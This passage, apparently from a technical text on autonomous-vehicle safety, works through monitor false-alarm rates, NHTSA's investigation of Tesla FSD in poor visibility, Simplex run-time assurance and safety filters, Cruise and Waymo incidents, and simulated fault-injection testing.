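Dangerous conditions are rare compared with ordinary driving, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs once per 1,000 hours, the monitor detects 95% of them, and it raises one false alarm per 100 hours. In 1,000 hours it raises an average of 0.95 real alarms and 10 false ones. The share of real alarms is

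0.95 / (0.95 + 10) = 8.7%.

In a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day, this means 950 real alarms, 10,000 false ones and 50 missed events every day.

If the alarm goes to a driver, the driver may learn to ignore it. If it goes directly to the brakes, the car slows down without cause about ten times for each time it slows down with cause, and a car behind may run into it. Reducing false alarms to one per 1,000 hours raises the share of real alarms to 49%, but at 0.1 nats per frame it also adds 23 frames to the delay, or 46 m of driving. Showing with 95% confidence that false alarms are that rare takes about 3,000 hours of normal driving without one.

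### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software (FSD) uses such a monitor in everyday driving. The software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to supervise it. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. It added a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver.

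The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area with sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. In one crash the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

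On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, including the fatal one. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. The investigation is now mainly about the monitor, because NHTSA changed its description of the problem from a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility in 2024 to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver in 2026.

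In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings concern individual crashes. NHTSA has not concluded that the vehicles have a safety defect, and it still refers to an "alleged defect" in its letters. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall.

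Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and started developing an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, if the cars had had the update, it might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. By that analysis, the other six would presumably have happened anyway. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

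During an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim. If the claim is correct, the technique would help with glare, but counting photons more accurately cannot recover the light that dense fog scatters between the lorry and the camera.

The nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how often the system warned drivers in time or how far the cars drove in fog and glare. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) describes a separate audit of crash reports that Tesla submitted several months or more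 after the crashes. Tesla attributes the delays to a data collection problem that it says it has fixed, according to Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla*. A letter from Senator Markey's office alleges that Tesla's automatic reporting can also miss severe crashes if they destroy the car's communication equipment.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026), several of which concern the delays and false alarms discussed above. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how much later the system alerts the driver. It also requests the alarm thresholds and counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed events. Another question is what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more missed detections. The answers could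 show whether late alerts came from weak evidence in the images or from thresholds that Tesla had raised to avoid false alarms, which the crash summaries alone do not establish.

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and requests any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to respond. It notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities. It also asks Tesla whether various public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

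Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the details of each crash and on the changes to reduce false alarms. In another crash, on 13 October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police vehicle, and its driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after that crash, describes NHTSA's investigation as still under way. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active in the October crash or that poor visibility played a part.

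NHTSA describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common, and Tesla built a monitor specifically for degraded visibility. Because these conditions were foreseen, the case is weak evidence about conditions that nobody thought of. It does suggest that identifying a condition and building a detector for it may not be enough.

### Why a warning to the driver comes too late

Suppose the car in the fog example leaves the braking to a human driver, who needs 2 s to notice the alert, look at the road and press the pedal. At 20 m/s the car covers 40 m in that time, but braking has to start within 16.7 m. Even an alert issued the instant the lorry comes into view is therefore 23.3 m too late. The driver starts braking 10 m from the lorry and hits it at 16.7 m/s, or 60 km/h.

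For the alert to work at the moment the lorry appears, the car must already be travelling at no more than 15.3 m/s (55 km/h), since

2 × 15.3 + 15.3² / (2 × 6) ≈ 50 m.

At 20 m/s, the alert has to come at least 1.2 s before the lorry is visible, so the system has to issue it in response to the fog. An attentive driver may react in less than 2 s, but one who has stopped watching the road may take much longer. In a letter during the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA expressed concern that an FSD function might encourage drivers, including drowsy ones, to rely too much on the system.

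### More kinds of sensors and fewer kinds of roads

Designers can avoid part of the problem instead of solving it. Radar waves pass through fog much better than visible light, and sun glare does not affect them. If a radar detects the lorry at 150 m, the car has

(150 − 33.3) / 20 = 5.8 s

before it must brake, enough for a driver who needs 2 s and a monitor that needs 30 frames. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues on these grounds that Tesla should not have given up radar. The article makes the same case for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but dense fog scatters laser light as well, so lidar is a less independent backup than radar.

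Musk justified turning the radar off by saying that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). The objection has some merit, since radar can mistake a bridge or a road sign for a stopped vehicle. If the camera and the radar each cause one false alarm per 100 hours and the car responds to both, it will respond to a false alarm every 50 hours. Even if the combination detects 99% of dangerous events, the share of alarms that are real falls from 8.7% to 4.7%. The car can reduce false alarms by giving the radar more weight only when the camera can't see far, but then it needs a reliable estimate of visibility, which a camera-only car also needs.

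The other approach is to restrict where and when the system operates. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. A designer could limit the car to 15 m/s whenever it cannot see lane markings beyond 50 m, or exclude fog altogether. The car still has to detect when it has left the permitted conditions, but it does not have to rely on the driving network for that. A weather service can report fog before the journey starts, and the car can calculate from the date, time and its location where it will face a low sun. These methods do not predict a dust cloud blowing across the road, and designers cannot list a condition that nobody has thought of as an exclusion.

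## Limiting the harm after a failure is detected

Many designs let a fallback controller act without waiting for a person, because a driver may need two seconds to react to a warning and a driverless car has nobody to warn. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a system rescued a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and he did not respond to a cockpit warning or to his instructor shouting over the radio. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

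A pilot normally flew that aircraft, and the rescue system needed only to track what the aircraft was doing and calculate when a dive would become impossible to stop. It did not need a model of how the pilot made decisions. Engineers can guard against a neural network's mistakes in the same way.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to neural networks, combining a learned controller that performs well but has no safety proof, a fallback controller that has been proved safe, and a decision module that chooses between them at every time step.

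The fallback controller can keep the plant safe only if it takes over in time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet but is certain to. The decision module therefore can't wait for an unsafe state. It has to keep the plant inside the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the plant safe. Phan and colleagues define this as the largest set R that contains no unsafe state and that the fallback controller never leaves:

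if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

Here s is the current state, β(s) is the fallback controller's command in that state, and f gives the state one time step later. At each step, the system works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the next state if the actuators carry out that command.
3. If the next state is in the recoverable set, the module passes the command on.
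4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over immediately, while the current state is still recoverable.

If the plant starts in the recoverable set, every step keeps it there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. This holds whatever commands the learned controller sends, even random ones, but it depends on the module having the true state and on f describing the real plant.

Researchers still propose this design for much larger networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) places a Simplex layer around controllers that use large pretrained models, because a model's good benchmark results do not show that the whole machine fails safely.

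### The switching rule for the car

Suppose the car is driving at 20 m/s towards an obstacle, and its fallback controller brakes at 6 m/s². From a distance d and a speed v, the car can stop in time if the margin

h = d − v²/(2 × 6)

is not negative. At 50 m, h is 16.7 m, as in the fog example.

The decision module checks every 0.1 s. A cautious module ignores what the network actually proposes and allows for the worst it could do, which is to accelerate at 3 m/s². In 0.1 s the car would then cover

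20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.02 m

and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 20.3²/12 = 34.34 m to stop. The fallback controller must therefore take over once the obstacle is closer than 2.02 + 34.34 = 36.4 m.

If the obstacle is 36.5 m away at one check, the network stays in control. Even if the car then accelerates as hard as it can, it is still 34.5 m from the obstacle at the next check, and the fallback controller stops it with about 14 cm to spare. A module that predicts the effect of the network's actual command can wait slightly longer before switching to the fallback. If the network proposes to hold the car's speed, 35.3 m is enough, because the car travels 2 m before the next check and needs 33.3 m to stop.

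For the car, the margin h follows from the formula for braking distance. For more complicated plants, such a function is hard to find. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) presents two methods for finding it automatically, one of which requires polynomial equations. The decision module predicts the margin one step ahead and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. It switches if the result is zero or less, or if the state is too close to the limits within which the error bound holds. Damare, Roy and colleagues tested this design on a simulated local power grid, where a neural network regulated the voltage from solar panels. They report that the grid stayed safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural network.

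### The same rule on a wet road

Now suppose rain has reduced the available braking to 3 m/s², but the decision module still uses 6 m/s². The fallback controller takes over at 36.4 m as intended and brakes as hard as the road allows. From 20 m/s it needs 20²/6 = 66.7 m to stop, so the car hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 3 × 36.4) = 13.5 m/s,

or about 49 km/h. The proof was correct and the program followed it exactly, but the proof was about a car on a dry road. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid if the real system deviates significantly from it.

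After 0.1 s of braking, the car's speed would have fallen by 0.3 m/s instead of 0.6 m/s. The residual would be unmistakable within a few more readings, but by then the obstacle would be much too close.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest a model that includes the uncertainty, so that the proof covers every case within a stated range. If the designer allows for braking anywhere between 3 and 6 m/s², the switching distance becomes

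2.02 + 20.3²/6 = 70.7 m.

This rule is safe on both surfaces, but on a dry road the car stops 37 m short of the obstacle. With only 50 m of visibility, the car would have to slow to about 17 m/s before it saw any obstacle. The range may still be too narrow. On ice that allows a deceleration of only 1 m/s², the switching distance is 208 m, and a car designed to assume ice everywhere would hardly move. The range therefore has to depend on conditions such as temperature and rainfall, and whoever chooses it must have thought of ice.

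### Handing control back

In the original Simplex architecture, once the fallback controller takes over, it stays in control unless a person switches the learned controller back on. This is acceptable if a failure ends the journey, but wasteful if the network made a single mistake. Phan and colleagues let the network take over again, and they retrain it while the fallback controller is driving. The network continues to propose commands, which are not carried out. A simulation predicts the effect of each one, and the training program gives a large penalty to any that would have led out of the recoverable set.

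The main test was a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 m to stop, and the rule adds 0.21 m for safety. The fallback controller takes over if the next step would bring the rover closer to an obstacle than the required distance, which is 0.41 m at top speed. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which leaves room for five steps at top speed. With the same threshold for switching in both directions, the two controllers might keep swapping.

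The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the fallback controller took over in 456 of those runs. The researchers then tested the network without any protection on 1,000 starts. Before retraining, it produced an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 updates, it produced an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less. Retraining did not improve the network steadily, as the average score was slightly worse after 20,000 updates than at the start. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so part of the gain may come from learning that particular field.

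The eight remaining runs show why the decision module has to stay in place after retraining. The module's guarantee also depends on Phan and colleagues' assumption that no obstacle protrudes more than 1 cm into the gap between two neighbouring distance sensors on the rover. This assumption is reasonable for round obstacles at least half a metre wide, but a thin pole could violate it.

Retraining does not correct a wrong plant model. In the wet-road example, the simulation would classify a command to hold 20 m/s at 40 m as safe, so training would not penalize the network for it.

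### Checking the plan at run time

A fallback controller that only brakes is easy to analyse, but a crowded airspace may need one that is too complex to prove safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that proof. At every step, the fallback controller takes the learned controller's command and adds a plan for reaching safety afterwards. A decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If not, or if the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan it approved.

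The plan must be permanently safe, so it has to end in a state the machine can maintain, such as standing still. The machine also needs a safe plan before it starts. After that, the module only replaces one safe plan with another, so both controllers can be wrong without causing a collision. The safety theorem would also hold for a module that rejected every new plan and never let the machine do anything useful. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove separately that the learned controller stays in full control if its commands are recoverable and the other two parts work as well as possible.

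Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that start evenly spaced on a circle and fly towards the opposite side. The fallback controller used neural networks that other researchers had trained to avoid collisions between two aircraft. The minimum separation was 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near collision.

| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
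|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on unnecessary detours. With 15 aircraft, the margin above the limit was half a foot, which was possible only because the simulated aircraft matched the model used for the checks.

In a separate test, the researchers allowed for errors in the positions and speeds of seven simulated robots. The module took about 2 milliseconds to calculate all the places each robot might reach. The range of possible places grows over the course of a plan, because a stored list of commands does not correct for errors. Long plans are therefore harder to approve than short ones.

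Simulating 15 aircraft takes longer. The program ran 55 times faster than real time for a single aircraft and chose new commands every 2 s. If it handled the aircraft one after another, it could look ahead only

2 × 55/15 = 7.3 s

before the next decision was due, whereas crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. The aircraft would remain safe on their stored plans, but they might spend much of their time following them. Faster code or several processors would probably solve this.

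### Changing a command instead of replacing it

Simplex switches abruptly from the network's command to full braking. A safety filter instead looks for the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed. A common rule limits how fast the margin may shrink, for example to no more than its current value per second. At 20 m/s, the margin h shrinks by 20 m per second if the car holds its speed, so the car may do this only while h is at least 20 m. For other cases, the rule gives a highest permitted acceleration of

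a = 6 × (h/v − 1).

| Distance to obstacle at 20 m/s | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | +2 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

If the network commands a constant speed, the filter starts braking gently at 53 m, whereas Simplex does nothing until about 36 m and then brakes fully. On the wet road, the earlier start reduces the impact speed from 13.5 to about 11 m/s. The car still crashes because the filter uses the same wrong value for the brakes.

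The filter must solve a small optimisation problem at every step. For one car on a straight road, this is the formula above, but in complicated situations there may be no permitted command, or the program may not find one in time. Mehmood and colleagues consider this a weakness of filters, because their own design would still have a stored plan.

Using a filter during training can also make a network worse. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum, replacing every unrecoverable command with a safe one, from which the network then learned. These networks never experienced the consequences of a bad command. When tested without the filter, each one proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks that were penalized for unsafe commands during training proposed none in 500 steps per run.

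The designs differ mainly in how much engineers must prove beforehand and how much the machine must compute while it runs:

| Design | Response to an unsafe command | Needed beforehand | Computed at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex | Fallback controller takes over and stays | Proof that the fallback controller is safe | Prediction of the next state |
| Neural Simplex | Fallback controller takes over until the network can resume | Proof that the fallback controller is safe | Prediction of the next state, plus retraining after a switch |
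| Black-Box Simplex | Machine follows the last approved plan | A correct decision module and one safe plan | Simulation of a complete plan |
| Safety filter | Closest permitted command replaces it | A set of states that some permitted command can always maintain | Search for the closest permitted command |

All four need an accurate plant model and reliable information about the current state.

### What the fallback controller shares with the failed part

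A fallback controller is least useful when it depends on the part that has just failed. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state of the plant. In a car, the distance to the obstacle might come from the same camera and network used for steering. If that network does not detect the lorry, the decision module calculates its margin for an empty road and never switches to the fallback controller. If the network detects the lorry only at 30 m, the fallback controller brakes at once, but the car still hits the lorry at 6.3 m/s, even on a dry road.

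Giving the decision module a separate sensor, such as a radar, removes part of this dependence. The module can also treat the limit of its view as an obstacle, so the car can stop within the visible distance. The module's estimate of visibility must not come from the driving network.

Both controllers also use the same brakes. If wear halves the braking force, the calculation is the same as for the wet road. Control software that compensates for a weak actuator keeps the machine steerable, but the recoverable set still shrinks, and the decision module needs the new limits. A shared computer is easier to avoid than shared brakes. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unproven controllers on their own hardware, so that a crash in one does not stop the decision module, and setting a time limit in case a controller never responds.

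### When stopping is dangerous

A slow rover can safely stand still, but other machines may have no state that is safe for long. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so Mehmood and colleagues let their F-16s fly in circles that do not intersect. Their model lets the aircraft circle forever, but a real one has to land before its fuel runs out, so the manoeuvre only gives a person time to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft that can wait in an orbit around another spacecraft. In their simplified equations, staying in this orbit takes no thrust and therefore no fuel.

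Phan and colleagues also tested their design on a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. A controller cannot take back a dose that was too large, so the fallback controller can only switch off the pump. They deliberately undertrained the network, and it proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, it did so in none. But "recoverable" here means only that blood sugar will not fall too low, which is the more urgent danger. With the pump off, blood sugar rises, which becomes dangerous after many hours, so the fallback has to end before then.

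After detecting a failure, a driverless car can stop in its lane, where it may be hit from behind, or pull over and possibly hit something on the way. Which is safer depends on what has happened, so choosing between them requires a diagnosis. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a wrong diagnosis added to a pedestrian's injuries. A car with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but also hit her. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

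In its November 2023 recall report to NHTSA, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software had detected the collision, and its response was to leave the traffic lane, which is sensible after many side impacts. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after such a crash. California had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation.

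The software needed less certainty to justify staying put than to justify moving. Suppose that waiting in the lane carries a 0.2% chance that another vehicle seriously injures someone, while moving is certain to injure anyone trapped under the car. If pulling over is otherwise harmless, it is more dangerous than waiting whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds 0.2%. A car that has just hit something and cannot detect what is underneath it can rarely rule out a chance that high. Simplex does not specifically protect against this mistake, because its recoverable set would have to include the position of a person whom the sensors no longer detect.

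### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis caused problems in San Francisco by stopping. A fire at a substation had cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark. Some of the taxis stopped in front of the dark lights with their hazard lights flashing. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them, as Fortune (2025) reported.

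In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. It reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many of them asked for confirmation that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays.

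All the cars shared the confirmation service, and the outage made them need it at the same time. Suppose a team can answer ten requests a minute and usually receives three. If an outage raises the number to 15, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait ten minutes. The team would have coped easily with the same number of dark lights spread over a month. This is a common cause failure, and testing one car at a time would not reveal it.

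The cars detected that the traffic lights were out, but their diagnosis was incomplete because they could not tell a broken light from a citywide outage. The most harmful failure was in the response, which left cars standing in traffic until someone answered their requests for confirmation. During the outage, Waymo suspended its service and told the cars to park. It then began to send them information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and announced changes to its emergency procedures. The cars will presumably ask for fewer confirmations, which would reduce the backlog of requests but also remove a check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution.

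### Slowing down for a flood and driving in

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it away (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*). Waymo recalled the software in all 3,791 affected vehicles.

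Here, unlike in the Tesla crashes, the software detected the hazard but did not respond adequately. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle, but it does not help in water deep enough to carry a car. The report does not give the cause, so it is unclear whether the software underestimated the depth or had no rule for stopping on faster roads. The car may also have been too close to stop when it recognised the water. At 40 mph, a car that can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road needs 53 m to stop.

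Always stopping at water would sometimes block traffic unnecessarily. In early May, a Waymo taxi blocked a street in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. To respond well in both cities, the cars need to know how deep the water is, which is hard to judge from its surface.

On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather information and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, so that they would avoid the same situation. The company was still working on a full remedy in May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

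This remedy works only if the warning comes before the flooding. Later, another empty Waymo taxi got stuck in a flood in Atlanta. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any of the flash-flood alerts that Waymo monitors. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the company's other internal triggers had not taken effect either. The restrictions relied on the weather service instead of the car to detect the hazard, and because the service was too slow for a sudden downpour, the car's own response was the only protection left.

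### Avoiding one hazard and meeting another

Avoiding one hazard can also take a car into another. In July 2026 Waymo filed a recall because its cars could drive into freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the car failed to recognise the zone, or it wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. A Simplex system would fail in the second way if its set of unsafe states included other vehicles but not closed lanes.

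*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and another three on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. One car also drove briefly onto the shoulder to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo soon stopped using freeways nationwide. At the end of November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed-lane problem. It had no final fix yet, so the interim remedy was again to keep the cars off the roads where the problem occurred.

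## Testing in simulation, and what a pass shows

Waymo learned about flooded roads and closed freeway lanes from cars already in service. Engineers can look for such problems earlier in a simulator, where they can crash a car thousands of times without hurting anyone. The simulator also holds the true position of every object, so a simple check can decide whether the car hit one. This gives engineers a test oracle, which Daftry and colleagues lacked in their forest flights.

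### The test procedure

A simulated test of fault tolerance usually has five steps:

1. The engineers choose a hazard, such as getting too close to the vehicle ahead.
2. They work out which wrong commands could cause it, and which faults, surroundings and traffic situations could lead to those commands.
3. A program injects one of the faults, for instance by adding 30 m to the distance that the radar reports.
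4. The simulation runs as a closed loop, like the control loop of a real car.
5. An automatic check decides whether the hazard occurred and whether a monitor raised an alarm in time.

Recorded video can't replace closed-loop simulation, in which the network's steering changes what the camera sees next. If the network steers slightly too far left, a recording continues as if the car were still in the middle of its lane, so it never shows whether the car would recover or drift out. Choosing which cases to simulate is usually the hardest part, because there are far more combinations of fault, moment and traffic than anyone can simulate.

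### Choosing faults by hazard analysis

Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, tested openpilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance software, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. They used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to choose the faults. This method identifies when it would be dangerous for the controller to give a command, omit it, mistime it or apply it for the wrong duration.

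Accelerating, for example, is dangerous when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and the headway time, the gap divided by the car's speed, is below a limit of 2 to 3 s. At 20 m/s, a gap of 36 m gives a headway time of 1.8 s. The injection program corrupted an input at such moments. It could falsify readings from the radar or the speed and steering sensors, change the outputs of the vision software, or alter the camera images to imitate rain, fog, snow or a dirty lens.

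The car started at 60 mph behind another vehicle, which behaved differently in each of five scenarios. The researchers ran 5,640 simulations, and another 5,640 in which the same faults began at a random time. At about 4.5 minutes per simulation, each set amounts to 18 days of computing.

| | Fault at a dangerous moment | Fault at a random time |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Runs in which the fault took effect | 3,678 | 5,640 |
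| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per fault that took effect | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards without an alert | 402 | 877 |

Rubaiyat and colleagues conclude that using hazard analysis to time the faults makes the tests more effective, since a larger share of the faults that took effect caused a hazard than with random timing. But in a third of the guided runs the dangerous situation never arose, so random timing produced more hazards for the same number of runs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of when a fault starts, because guided faults ended when the dangerous situation did, while random ones lasted until the end of the run.

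In the guided runs, 30.5% of the hazards occurred without any alert from openpilot. When it issued an alert, the average time before the hazard ranged from 2.7 to 6.1 s, depending on the scenario. Rubaiyat and colleagues compare this with an average driver reaction time of 1.8 s and conclude that drivers generally have enough time. But some alerts may have come much closer to the hazard than the average, and many drivers need longer than 1.8 s to react.

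### Choosing faults with a predictive model

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) uses a statistical model to select which faults to inject. Its tool, DriveFI, uses much the same safety margin as the Simplex example, where the margin δ is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the stopping distance. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. In one example, the car is accelerating on a motorway at 33.5 m/s when another vehicle cuts in and reduces δ from 20 m to 2 m. If a fault raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, even full braking comes too late. The same fault a few seconds earlier might have done no harm.

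The researchers used a Bayesian network to find such moments. This is a diagram of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that influence it. They trained it on simulated runs with and without random faults. For each candidate fault, DriveFI sets the affected variable to the faulty value and leaves everything the fault can't influence unchanged from the fault-free run. It then calculates the car's most likely speed and direction one step later and uses them to calculate the new δ. This takes far less time than simulating the fault.

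The researchers applied DriveFI to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in three city scenarios. Each scenario had 2,400 camera frames and 41 types of fault, giving 98,400 candidate faults. At 9 minutes per run, simulating all the candidates for one scenario would have taken 615 days. DriveFI selected 561 faults in less than four hours, and simulating those took about 54 hours. Of these, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, usually a collision with a pedestrian. About 5,000 random injections into Apollo and a driving system from NVIDIA, made over several weeks, caused no hazards.

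The scenarios contained about 295,000 candidates, so at least one in 640 was hazardous. The true share may be higher, because nobody simulated the candidates that the Bayesian network rejected. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast with bit flips in openpilot's network. Random flips almost never caused a hazard, but selected ones often did.

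A long series of random tests can therefore pass just because it missed the few dangerous moments. Targeted tests find those moments, but they don't measure how often a car on the road would fail, because the faults are chosen for their danger. The 82% is the share of those chosen faults that turned out to be dangerous.

### Running the real computer in a simulated world

An ordinary simulation may run the driving software on a powerful workstation, where it never falls behind. The smaller computer in a car can produce a result late or lose a camera frame. Engineers can include these effects by connecting the car's computer to the simulator, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing.

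Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, describe such a setup. A workstation simulates the road and sends camera images to an embedded NVIDIA computer, which returns driving commands. The researchers tested two systems. The modular one uses separate networks for perception and planning and a conventional controller for the final commands, while the other, PilotNet, is a single network that turns camera images directly into steering. They delayed camera frames until the software had to discard them, and recorded how often the car completed its task:

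| System and task | 1% of frames lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Modular, sharp bend | 100% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Modular, overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |
| PilotNet, keeping its lane | 100% | 94.2% | 90.3% |
| PilotNet, sharp bend | 98.4% | 92.6% | 84.6% |

At ten frames a second, losing 10% of frames means losing one frame a second on average. If the test had covered only following a vehicle, this loss would have seemed unimportant.

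Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write the test programs. They estimate that it cuts the preparation time for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. A campaign of 1,000 runs with 20 types of fault would take 203 hours instead of 440, because the runs themselves take 200 hours either way. In the most difficult case, with 10% of frames lost, the car completed 62.3% of the overtaking tasks in the generated tests and 54.6% in the handwritten ones, so the generated tests revealed about a sixth fewer failures. Both sets of tests run in the same simulator, so even perfect agreement between them would not show that either resembles a real road.

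### What a simulator has to get right

Hardware-in-the-loop testing removes the need to model the computer, but the simulator still has to represent the plant, the sensors, the faults and how often each condition occurs. It can get some of these right and others wrong.

If the plant model is wrong, for example because it uses dry-road braking for a wet road, the simulated car can stop safely where a real one would crash. The formulas that DriveFI uses to predict stopping distances leave out skidding, banked roads and weather. Jha and colleagues acknowledge this and say that engineers could add these factors. Without them, DriveFI may miss a fault that is critical only on a slippery road.

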